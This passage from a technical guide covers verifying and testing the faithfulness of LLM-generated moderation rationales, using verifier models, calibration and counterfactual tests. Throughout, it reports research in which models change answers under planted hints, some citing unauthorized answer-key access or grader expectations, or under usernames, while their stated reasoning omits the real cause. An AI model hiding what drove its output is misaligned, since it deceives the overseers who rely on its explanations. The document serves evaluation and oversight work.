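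Adding more models does not necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors, but weaker models in the panel may also have lowered its accuracy.

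Choosing models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better, and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more agreement between models from the same company, but only slightly more.

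*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more favourable result, that a vote across models can select answers better than a model trained to score individual reasoning steps. Its analysis predicts that the benefit depends on how much the models' errors differ. The forum can measure this on its golden set by counting how often two models agree on a wrong label. If they agree on 350 of 400 comments and 28 of those labels are wrong, the error rate when they agree is 8%.

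### Choosing which rationale to keep

Suppose four of five samples label a comment harassment and one labels it acceptable. If the forum accepts the majority label, it has to take the rationale from one of those four, because the fifth rationale supports the other label. A moderator should still read the fifth one in borderline cases, since it may be the only one that takes into account a quotation or a joke in the comment.

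The forum can group the four rationales by the rule and the quoted words they rely on, and take the largest group. Within it, the best candidate is a rationale that quotes the comment for every reason it gives, with similarity to the other rationales as a tie-breaker. Choosing by similarity alone, which would select B in the earlier example, favours vague rationales. "The comment addresses Dana dismissively" overlaps with every other rationale about that comment, but does not show that the comment breaks the policy. The forum should still check the chosen rationale against the comment, by hand or with a verifier, because a rationale in the largest group can be unsound.

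If two groups have compatible reasons, such as the belittling remark and the order to leave, the forum can keep one rationale from each. Merging them into a new text is riskier, because it might combine conflicting details and none of the sampled labels was based on it.

Voting creates a similar problem for a forum that has to tell people why it removed their comments. The forum applies a label when at least three of five samples agree on it, so no single rationale led to the label, but the rationale the forum publishes comes from only one of those samples.

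### Stable but unfaithful reasons

Suppose all five samples label the comment to Dana harassment and cite the insult, with a mean similarity of 0.95 and a semantic entropy of zero. When the developer resubmits the comment under rosebed_jo, all five samples label it acceptable. The measures showed strong agreement even though the model gave the same unfaithful reason five times.

Voting can cancel out random influences on a label, but not an influence that appears in every prompt, such as the username. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) raises this concern about self-consistency in general. It cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which biasing features of a prompt, such as a suggested wrong answer, changed models' answers without a corresponding change in their stated reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, also concludes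 that consistency and consensus are misleading indicators of faithfulness. It tests faithfulness by removing text from the case and checking whether the answer changes.

Disagreement does not prove a rationale is unfaithful either. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input. They say this complicates tests that assume a fixed reasoning process behind each prediction. One run might respond mainly to the insult and another to the order to leave, and each rationale could be faithful to its own run.

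A model from another developer could give the forum a clue, if usernames do not affect that model's labels. It would also label the comment to Dana harassment, and might write the same rationale. But it would label "Lovely roses, Dana" acceptable, while the forum's model labels it harassment when the username is troll_king88. The forum would then send that comment to a moderator, who would still have to change the username to find out why the models disagreed.

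## Reviewing rationales with a verifier model

A verifier can check all 20,000 rationales, while moderators can read only a few hundred. It can also catch a mistake that the forum's model repeats in every sample, unless the verifier makes it too. How many defects it catches depends on the kind of verifier, the information it is given and how readily it rejects a rationale.

### Four kinds of verifier

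| Verifier | What it reads | What it returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | often only the rationale | the chance that the label is wrong | cannot compare the rationale with the comment |
| Entailment model | two texts, such as the comment and one statement about it | whether the first guarantees the second, contradicts it or does neither | may reject a fair inference |
| Step scorer | the task and the reasoning up to a given step | a number for each step | the number may not measure truth |
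| Critique writer | the task, the rationale and any instructions | a written critique and a verdict | the critique may only defend the verdict |

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label what teachers said in maths lessons, for example as repeating a student's words or asking for a student's reasoning. The models produced 30,300 labels with short explanations, covering about 10,500 different utterances. The researchers then trained a simple text classifier, a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees), to predict from the explanation's words whether the label matched the experts' label.

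The classifier was right 81% of the time on lessons kept out of training, with an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines precision, the share of items put in a class that belong there, and recall, the share of that class's items that the classifier finds. Judging by the published figures, about 54% of the test labels were in the scored class, so a classifier that put every label in that class would have an F1 of 0.70.

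Some words signalled a mismatch between the explanation and the label. "Restating" means repeating a student's words exactly, so "verbatim" suggested a correct label and "rephrase" a wrong one. Wrong labels also tended to come with longer explanations and more hedging, such as "might" and "could". But the classifier's input did not include the lesson, so it could not check whether an explanation was true. A short, confident but invented explanation, such as "This is the author's fifth message telling Dana to leave", would show none of these signs of error.

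The forum would also struggle to train such a classifier. Ahtisham and colleagues used about 24,000 labelled examples, while the forum's golden set has 400. The clues depend on the model's writing style, too. F1 was above 0.85 for labels from o3 and GPT-5, but 0.75 for Claude's.

An entailment model receives the comment as input, so it should find that the comment guarantees "The comment tells Dana to leave" but not the claim about a fifth message. "The comment implies that Dana cannot think" is harder to judge because the comment never states it, and a strict entailment model might reject this fair reading. The forum can test supportiveness separately by checking whether the policy and the rationale's statements together guarantee the label. In 2024, Jacovi and colleagues released REVEAL, an early benchmark for verifiers that made a similar separation. People marked whether each step of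 a model's answer was relevant, whether a source passage supported it and whether it followed logically. Verifiers at the time were worst at checking logic and spotting contradictions.

A step scorer, or process reward model, gives each step a number, and the developer rejects steps below a cut-off. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that these models only measure whether a step could lead to a correct final answer. When there are only two possible labels, a high score is weak evidence that the step is sound, because a step that cites an invented fifth message leads to the label "harassment" just as surely as one that cites a real insult.

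The critique writer is usually a general language model with a suitable prompt. Its critique can save moderators time, because checking one specific objection is quicker than checking a whole rationale. However, the critique is itself a model-written rationale, with the same problems. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong verdicts by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model accepted a faulty step, its critique often repeated the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. When it rejected a correct step, its critique often presented a quibble about wording as an error. Altering the model's internal activity just before it began to write about a step could also change the verdict, which suggests that the verdict was already partly determined by then.

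### A small verifier and a large teacher

A forum that pays for a large model to write its rationales may want to check them with a small, cheap one. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The same models then checked all the solutions without a reference answer.

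Errors were harder to catch when they came from models that were better at solving problems. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other easily visible errors. A strong model that misses a case early tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound.

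Mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys may explain part of the drop. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and a problem with a wrong listed answer would nearly always qualify. A strong model's correct solution to such a problem would count as an error, and a verifier that accepted it would appear to have missed that error.

Even so, the effect on the forum could be large. Its verifier would miss 768 of the 2,400 defective rationales if it caught 68% of them, and 1,992 if it caught 17%. A forum that tested the verifier on a weaker model's rationales could expect to miss 768 and actually miss closer to 1,992.

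On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct solutions, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the answers, so their own mistakes led them to reject correct solutions. In the hard group, 39% of the false rejections contained such a mistake. But Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was correct, so some of these "false" rejections may have been fair objections to bad reasoning. For the forum, sarcastic or ambiguous comments are the equivalent of hard problems, and a verifier that misreads one will reject a rationale that interpreted it correctly.

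A larger verifier did not always help. Zhou and colleagues measured how much filtering solutions with GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of correct ones among those kept. When the solutions came from strong models, or the problems were very easy or very hard, neither verifier raised it by more than about 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o had little advantage. There are few errors to remove on very easy problems, and in the other cases neither verifier could find many of the errors.

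Newer evidence is more favourable to small verifiers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four open models with two leading commercial ones on proofs that people had graded. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A small verifier may therefore be good enough for the forum, but only a test on the teacher's own rationales can show whether it is. Many of the forum's defects are also easy to catch. For example, any competent model can check whether a quoted phrase appears in the comment.

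### Verifiers that accept almost everything

Pandit and colleagues used problems from recent mathematics olympiads to build a harder test of verifiers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians judged each of the 1,860 steps in them. The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. A step failed if it was wrong, poorly justified or based on an earlier error, and 42% of the steps failed.

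One task was to find the first error in a solution. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawless solutions that the verifier accepts and the share of flawed ones in which it finds the first error, so it is low if either share is low. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large step scorer, got 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older benchmark that mixes school and olympiad problems, but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model used to write critiques, got 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*.

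The weak verifiers failed because they accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's published scores for judging single steps imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct ones and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. The average of the two rates is 56%, which makes the verifier look mediocre rather than useless. The overall share of correct verdicts would be even more misleading at the forum's 12% defect rate, because a verifier with these rates would be right 88% of the time while passing 2,064 of the 2,400 defective rationales.

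Pandit and colleagues also examined errors that Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open verifiers, had missed. It accepted a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value. Forum rationales can have the same kind of gap. The policy forbids belittling a member instead of replying to them, and a rationale might show that a comment mocks Dana but leave out whether it also answers her.

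More reasoning helped the verifiers. When gpt-oss-120B went from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, its score for judging single steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts was barely better than a single quick verdict. A forum with a fixed budget would probably do better to use it for one careful verdict than for many quick ones.

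Pandit and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the best current ones would presumably score higher. Small models still scored poorly on the benchmark in 2026. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Qwen3-8B with an ordinary prompt found the first error in 13% of the flawed solutions, even when it could reason at length.

### Setting the strictness

Asking a verifier to be more critical is easy, but it costs good rationales. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* calls a verifier under-critical when it accepts a flawed solution and over-critical when it rejects a correct one. The paper compared several ways of making Qwen3-8B stricter on *Hard2Verify*:

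| Method | Flawed solutions in which it found the error | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 12.8% | 94.0% |
| Stricter prompt | 18.0% | 78.6% |
| Stricter prompt, majority of eight verdicts | 18.8% | 92.1% |
| Stricter prompt with adjusted internal activity | 21.5% | 76.2% |

The stricter prompt has a higher harmonic mean than the ordinary one, 29.1 to 22.4, but the forum might still prefer the ordinary one. If the same changes applied to the forum's rationales, the stricter prompt would catch about 125 more of the 2,400 defective ones and discard about 2,700 more of the 17,600 good ones. The vote among eight verdicts looks much better, since it would catch 144 more defects than the ordinary prompt and lose only 334 more good rationales, but it costs about eight times as much to run. The vote helped by cancelling out occasional unfair rejections, and added almost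 nothing to the number of errors found.

The last row uses a method called VerifySteer, which works only on models whose internals the developer can access:

1. The verifier judges each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times. The developer keeps the solutions where it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted everything.
2. The developer records the model's internal activity at the paragraph break just before it discusses the faulty step, and averages this separately for the right and the wrong verdicts.
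3. The difference between the two averages gives a direction from lenient to strict. Correct solutions give an opposite direction in the same way.
4. For each new solution, a small classifier estimates whether it is correct. The developer then pushes the model's activity towards strictness or leniency, but only at paragraph breaks where it does not already point that way.

The method did better on FARE-20B, a version of gpt-oss-20B trained further as a verifier. It raised the share of errors found from 28.5% to 37.3% and the share of correct solutions accepted from 76.2% to 81.0%. Making the verifier stricter on every solution, by contrast, finds more errors but accepts fewer correct solutions.

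A forum that uses a commercial model has to adjust the prompt instead, and a prompt with good published results may not suit its material. The stricter prompts in this study did not transfer well even from one maths benchmark to the other.

### Judging the whole rationale or each step

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) found that a verifier's false alarms depend heavily on how much it has to judge at once. They took 450 maths solutions, with a median of 13 steps, in which people had approved every step. They had a model replace one middle step in each solution with a plausible version that did not follow, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Three judge models then did two tasks: judging the next step after seeing only the steps before it, and finding the first bad step, if there was one, after seeing the whole solution.

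| Judge | Single step: bad ones caught | Single step: good ones flagged | Whole solution: altered ones flagged | Whole solution: right step named | Whole solution: flawless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

o4-mini looks like a good verifier on single steps, but when it checked whole solutions, it flagged 40% of the ones without a planted error. At those rates, it would flag about 9,400 of the forum's 20,000 rationales, and only 24% of the flagged ones would be defective.

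False alarms still add up when the verifier judges each statement separately. Suppose a rationale makes four true statements and the verifier wrongly flags each with a probability of 10.4%, independently of the others. It will flag at least one 1 − 0.896⁴, or 36%, of the time. If the forum discards a rationale for a single flag, the false-alarm rate per statement must be much lower than the rate the forum will accept per rationale.

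Asking a verifier for a separate verdict on each step can still help it find mistakes. Pandit and colleagues compared this method, taking the first step marked wrong as the first error, with asking for the first error directly. Step-by-step verdicts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6, so the forum should try both methods on its own verifier.

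The verifier's instructions should also be adapted. Under the step-by-step prompt, which *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses with GPT-5.4 mini, the verifier must reject any step that depends on an earlier error. This makes sense for a proof, but a rationale for a forum comment's label often gives two independent reasons, and an error in the first does not make the second false. It is clearer to have the verifier judge each statement against the comment, and then decide whether the true ones are enough to justify the label.

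*C2-Faith* also tested whether judges detect missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and had the judges score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% missing, the judges still gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3, compared with a reference score of 2.2. GPT-4.1 produced the reference score after seeing the full solution and a list of the deleted steps, so the exact size of the gap depends on one model's scoring. The judges' ranking of the solutions matched the reference ranking only weakly.

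A forum verifier could miss gaps in a rationale because it can fill them in from the comment. If a rationale calls the comment harassment only because it mentions the length of Dana's post, the verifier can still find the insult in the comment and accept the conclusion. To test supportiveness, the forum should tell the verifier to use only the reasons the rationale gives.

The forum's errors are probably harder to catch than the planted ones because they involve less mathematical notation. The bad steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed, and most of the errors that all three judges missed were in ordinary language. A reversed sign visibly conflicts with the line above it, but a subtle misreading of a comment may not conflict with anything in the rationale.

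Mittal and Arike call a solution faithful if its steps follow logically and no essential step is missing. Such a solution is sound and complete in the terms defined earlier. The rationale about Dana's insult would pass both tests even though the username determined the label.

### What to show the verifier

The verifier needs to see the label to judge whether the rationale supports it, but not to judge whether the rationale's statements are true. If it sees a label it disagrees with, it may reject a rationale whose statements are all accurate, as people tend to do when they give one overall score. The forum can avoid this by first asking whether the statements are true, with the label and the concluding sentence removed, and then showing the label in a second request that asks whether the rationale supports it.

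A known correct label is useful for a different question, whether the model's label is right. It can keep the verifier from rejecting a good rationale when it misjudges a difficult comment. But it could also make the verifier lenient towards any rationale that reaches the right label, and the forum has known labels only for comments moderators have already ruled on. Usernames are best left out, since they might sway the verifier as they sway the forum's model.

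A verifier can also be given rival rationales. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tested this in *EVADE* with 500 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. People can reasonably disagree about these labels. Four models first wrote reasons for each possible label, covering an average of nearly three labels per pair, while four human experts together had justified only 1.8. Each model then scored its own reasons from 0 to 1 for how well they supported the label.

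Llama 3.3 70B gave explanations an average score of 0.85 when it was shown them one at a time, but 0.65 when it was shown all its explanations for the same pair together, including those for the other labels. An explanation that seems convincing alone may look weak beside a better one for the opposite label.

Lower scores are useful only if they go to explanations for wrong labels, and the results on this were mixed. Zuo and colleagues ranked the labels by score and counted how many of the 100 most suspect labels the human experts had flagged as their own errors. For Llama 3.3 70B, the count rose from 24 when it scored explanations one at a time to 31 when it was given explanations from all four models. For Qwen2.5-72B, the count fell from 26 to 22. Even at best, about seven in ten of the most suspect labels were not among the errors the experts had identified.

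In the simplest version for the forum, a model argues that a comment is acceptable, and the verifier sees this argument next to the rationale for "harassment". This could help the verifier notice when a rationale fails to account for a quotation or a joke. But it could also persuade the verifier to reject a correct rationale, so the forum should test it on the golden set first.

The verifier should preferably come from a different model family than the teacher. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* cites 2025 work by Lu and colleagues in which models tended to accept flawed solutions written by themselves or by related models. This favouritism is hard to separate from other causes. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, but GPT-5 also missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may have been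 harder to find. Gemini also accepted 93% of its own correct steps and only 85% of GPT-5's, which may reflect favouritism.

### Agreement between verifiers is not accuracy

Developers sometimes support a verifier's verdicts by showing that other models agree with them. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to grade whether the reasoning in a solution supported its final answer fully, partly or not at all. They told it to ignore whether the answer was correct. To check the grades, they had two other models grade 16 solutions. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 between o3 and gpt-oss-20B and 0.65 between o3 and Gemini 3 Flash.

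With only 16 solutions, one changed grade would move kappa by about 0.1 if the three grades were equally common. All 16 came from one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at three points in its training. Rahman and colleagues also report "fair alignment" with a small human check, but give no figures for it. The human check is needed to judge accuracy, because the three models could all have made the same mistake, such as treating a smooth derivation as a complete one.

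Two verifiers can agree closely and still miss most defects, as an invented result for the forum's golden set shows. Each verifier flags 30 of the 400 rationales, and 26 of those are flagged by both. They therefore agree on 392 rationales, or 98%, with a kappa of 0.86. But only 12 of the rationales that each flags are defective, and they are the same 12, so both verifiers miss the same 36 of the 48 defects. The verdicts alone would not reveal this, and adding a third verifier that missed the same defects would only make the agreement look more impressive.

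Disagreement between verifiers is more informative, since at least one must be wrong. In *C2-Faith*, all three judges caught 80% of the planted bad steps on the single-step task, and Mittal and Arike estimate that combining them could catch over 98%. That would mean treating a step as bad when any judge flags it, so the results would also include the false alarms of all three.

### Calibrating a verifier on the golden set

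The forum can choose between verifiers and settings on one half of its golden set and keep the other half for a final measurement. Suppose the first half contains 24 defective rationales and 176 good ones, and the verifier gives each a suspicion score. The forum tries three cut-offs and scales the results up to all 20,000 rationales:

| Cut-off | Defects caught (of 24) | Good ones flagged (of 176) | Defective rationales passed | Good rationales flagged | Defective share of those passed |
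|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12 | 4 | 1,200 | 400 | 6.5% |
| Middle | 19 | 18 | 500 | 1,800 | 3.1% |
| Strict | 22 | 53 | 200 | 5,300 | 1.6% |

The best cut-off depends on what the forum does with flagged rationales. If moderators spend three minutes reading each one, the lenient cut-off takes 80 hours, the middle one 185 and the strict one 375. Moving from lenient to middle adds 9 minutes of reading for each additional defect caught, and moving from middle to strict adds 38. If the forum deletes flagged rationales instead, the strict cut-off requires no reading but removes 30% of the good rationales, likely the ones about difficult comments.

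With so few defects in the sample, the true catch rates could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower than the measured rates. The forum should therefore not choose one cut-off over another just because it caught one more defect.

*EVADE* illustrates why a cut-off has to come from human judgements. Zuo and colleagues chose theirs by comparing the labels that survived at each cut-off with the labels people had given. Raising the cut-off towards 0.8 generally brought the two sets of labels closer together, but raising it further removed too many valid labels. The best value differed between models and prompts, so a score of 0.7 may mean "probably fine" from one verifier and "probably defective" from another.

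A single overall catch rate can hide a serious weakness. In the study of maths lessons, the general classifier had an F1 of about 0.93 for one category and 0.15 for another. The forum should count mistakes separately for the two labels and for unsound and unsupportive rationales. A verifier might catch most invented facts and still pass nearly every rationale that is true but beside the point.

If the golden set has too few defects of some kinds to measure how often the verifier catches them, the forum can reuse the spoiled rationales it tested its moderators with, and add others with a changed quotation or a missing decisive reason. These tests show whether the verifier can catch obvious defects. The forum should keep their results separate from the measured catch rate, because the model's own mistakes, which the verifier has to catch in use, are probably subtler than the planted ones.

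The forum should also run the verifier twice on the same rationales. If 10% of the verdicts change, a rationale near the cut-off passes or fails partly by luck, and a longer critique or an average of several scores may be worth the extra compute. The forum can send rationales that remain doubtful to a stronger check.

The final measurement on the other half of the golden set applies only to the current teacher. If the forum switches to a stronger model, the catch rate measured on the old defective rationales will probably be too high, because a stronger model's errors are harder to see. The new model may also produce fewer defects, in which case moderators will have to read more of its rationales to find enough defective ones for a new measurement.

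## Testing whether the rationale reflects what produced the label

The forum can't tell from the comment, the label and the rationale whether the model responded to the insult or to the username. To find out, it has to change something and run the model again. It can change a fact in the input, add a hint about the answer, or edit the reasoning before the model gives its label.

### Changing one fact in the input

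The developer who found the username problem ran two quick tests. A fuller version combines both comments with both usernames and repeats each combination to allow for chance. These are invented results for 20 runs of each:

| Comment | "Harassment" under troll_king88 | "Harassment" under rosebed_jo |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana, ten paragraphs and still no point..." | 20 | 1 |
| "Lovely roses, Dana" | 19 | 0 |

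Changing the username moves the harassment rate by 95 percentage points for either comment, while changing the comment moves it by 5. If the 20 rationales for the insult under troll_king88 all cite the insult and never the username, they are unfaithful, even though they are sound. The developer should also try other usernames, because troll_king88 and rosebed_jo differ in more than the word "troll".

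To see how common the problem is, the forum can swap usernames on 1,000 random comments and relabel them, then rerun the same comments unchanged as a control. If 80 labels change after the swap and 30 change in the control, usernames probably affect the labels of a substantial number of comments. The forum can then leave usernames out of the prompt and relabel all 20,000 comments, so it doesn't have to find the affected rationales one by one.

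In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a similar example. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations usually cited the applicants' skills, traits and ages, but never gender.

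Their method extends this test to every fact in a question:

1. A second model lists the facts and suggests other plausible values for each.
2. It rewrites the question with one fact changed or removed.
3. The tested model answers each version several times. The shift in its answers gives the fact's effect.
4. The second model reads the explanations and records how often they imply that each fact mattered.
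5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the facts' effects and how often the explanations cite them.

For the comment to Dana, the forum could measure an effect as the change in the harassment rate. Suppose it gets these results:

| Fact | Effect on the harassment rate | Share of rationales that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 60 points | 0% |
| Belittling remark | 5 points | 95% |
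| Order to leave | 5 points | 90% |
| Mention of the post's length | 0 points | 40% |

The correlation is about −0.79, so the rationales mostly cite the facts that mattered least. Four facts are too few for a precise score, so Matton and colleagues pool information across questions. They measure effects with a statistic that also works for more than two answers.

Changing one fact at a time can miss a real cause. If the belittling remark and the order to leave are each enough for "harassment", removing either one leaves the label unchanged, and a truthful rationale looks unfaithful. The forum should therefore also remove both together. A larger limit is that the test covers only the facts that a person or the second model lists.

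### Predicting labels from the rationale

Another way to test a rationale is to measure how much it helps a reader predict the model's labels for similar comments. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this with a measure from Mayne and colleagues. Three predictor models saw a question and the tested model's answer, then guessed its answer to a similar question, once with its reasoning and once without. The score is

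(accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The three starting models scored between 30% and 38% on decisions such as whether a patient has diabetes.

No explanation can make an inconsistent model fully predictable. If the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, even a perfect predictor is right only 90% of the time, so the highest possible score in this example is 67%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues then trained the models to reason more briefly, and the score fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases, mostly because the models became less consistent. The score for one version of Olmo3-7B fell from 77% to 12% on the diabetes questions. Its reasoning still named blood glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.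 A low score can mean that the stated reason is false or that the model is inconsistent, and rerunning the same inputs helps to tell which.

The reasoning was least useful in the most important cases, where the answer differed between the two questions. In those cases, reading it lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. In one pair of questions, the patients differed only in genetic risk. Olmo3-7B answered no for the first patient, with reasoning that played down genetic risk, but yes for the second. All three predictors relied on that reasoning and wrongly predicted no for the second patient.

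### Planting a hint

A hint test introduces an influence known to the developer, then checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues on biasing features, such as a pattern in the position of the answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

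Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint towards a particular wrong option.
3. If it switches to that option, the test counts the hint as an influence.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint as a reason for the answer.

The acknowledgement rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. It also depended on the hint:

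| What the hint said about the answer | Switches to the hinted option | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

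DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 75%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the gap. A hint test therefore does not measure a fixed rate that would also apply to usernames.

Young did not rerun the questions without the hints, so some of the switches may have had other causes. A sixth kind of hint, which only moved the target option to first place, produced 186 switches. If chance alone produced that many switches for each kind of hint, it would account for 29% of those in the table's first row. It would be false to attribute those switches to the hint, and excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

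Angdembay and colleagues measured this problem in their own hint test, in which answers varied more from run to run. They collected questions that a model first got wrong and then answered correctly with a hint. When they asked the same questions again without the hint, the model got 59% of them right.

The result also depends on which text the developer checks. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognized, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a forum that keeps only a 60-word rationale could discard the trace that mentions the username.

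For its own hint test, the forum could take comments that the model labels acceptable in five out of five runs and add "Another moderator has marked this as harassment". It would then count how often the label changes and how often the rationale mentions the other moderator. This would measure the model's general tendency to report that kind of influence, but wouldn't identify which of the existing 20,000 rationales are unfaithful.

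### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint, and this decision can change the result considerably. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways:

| Scoring method | Traces counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| Search for 38 text patterns that refer to the hints | 74.4% |
| The same search, then a vote of three models on traces with no match | 82.6% |
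| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the answer depended on the hint | 69.7% |

The last two methods disagreed most about the professor hint, where they counted 97.3% and 53.9% of the traces as faithful. Their kappa was 0.06, barely better than chance. In 883 cases, only the method with the text search counted the trace as faithful, and in 2 cases only Claude did. The methods also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other.

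Most of this disagreement comes from traces that mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. The model might note that a professor prefers B, work through the problem and settle on B for other stated reasons. The text search counts that as faithful, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical questions with misleading cues. The share of Qwen3-4B's responses that presented the cue as confirmation of a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37% under the strongest pressure to be brief.

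Young did not compare the three methods with human labels, so the results do not show which is most accurate. The forum should choose its definition to suit its needs. A keyword search would find the username in the rationale "troll_king88 mocks Dana's long post", but a moderator reading that sentence would not learn that the username decided the label.

### Hints that act through the written reasoning

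Zaman and Srivastava argue that a hint can shape the written reasoning, and the reasoning can then shape the answer, without the hint ever appearing in the text. In that case the reasoning is not just an excuse added to a finished decision. They separate two routes by mixing inputs and reasoning from different runs. Suppose, in the forum's case, that a borderline comment gets these probabilities of "harassment":

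| Username shown | Rationale supplied | Probability of "harassment" |
|---|---|---|
| rosebed_jo | written under rosebed_jo | 0.20 |
| troll_king88 | written under rosebed_jo | 0.30 |
| rosebed_jo | written under troll_king88 | 0.65 |

The direct effect of the username is 0.30 − 0.20, or 0.10. The indirect effect, through the rationale, is 0.65 − 0.20, or 0.45. The username therefore affects the label mostly by changing the rationale, for example by leading the model to call a remark sarcastic.

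Zaman and Srivastava ran this analysis on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt included a hint from a professor, the indirect effect was positive for every model and dataset, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In another test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. For Llama 3.2 3B, this changed about 20–40% of the answers whose traces counted as unfaithful in the professor-hint test.

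Defenders of hint tests can reply that a rationale can influence the label without explaining it. A rationale that calls "Lovely roses, Dana" sarcastic may help to produce the label, but it still leaves out why the model detected sarcasm, so a moderator who reads it will not expect the label to change with the username. The indirect effect is also partly unsurprising, because a trace that names the hinted answer makes that answer more likely, even if the model had settled on it before writing.

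To test their view that many such traces are merely incomplete, Zaman and Srivastava drew repeated samples and calculated the chance that at least one of up to 16 mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B and stayed below 50% for the other two models. But drawing more samples raises the chance anyway. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 will, though a moderator normally sees only one rationale.

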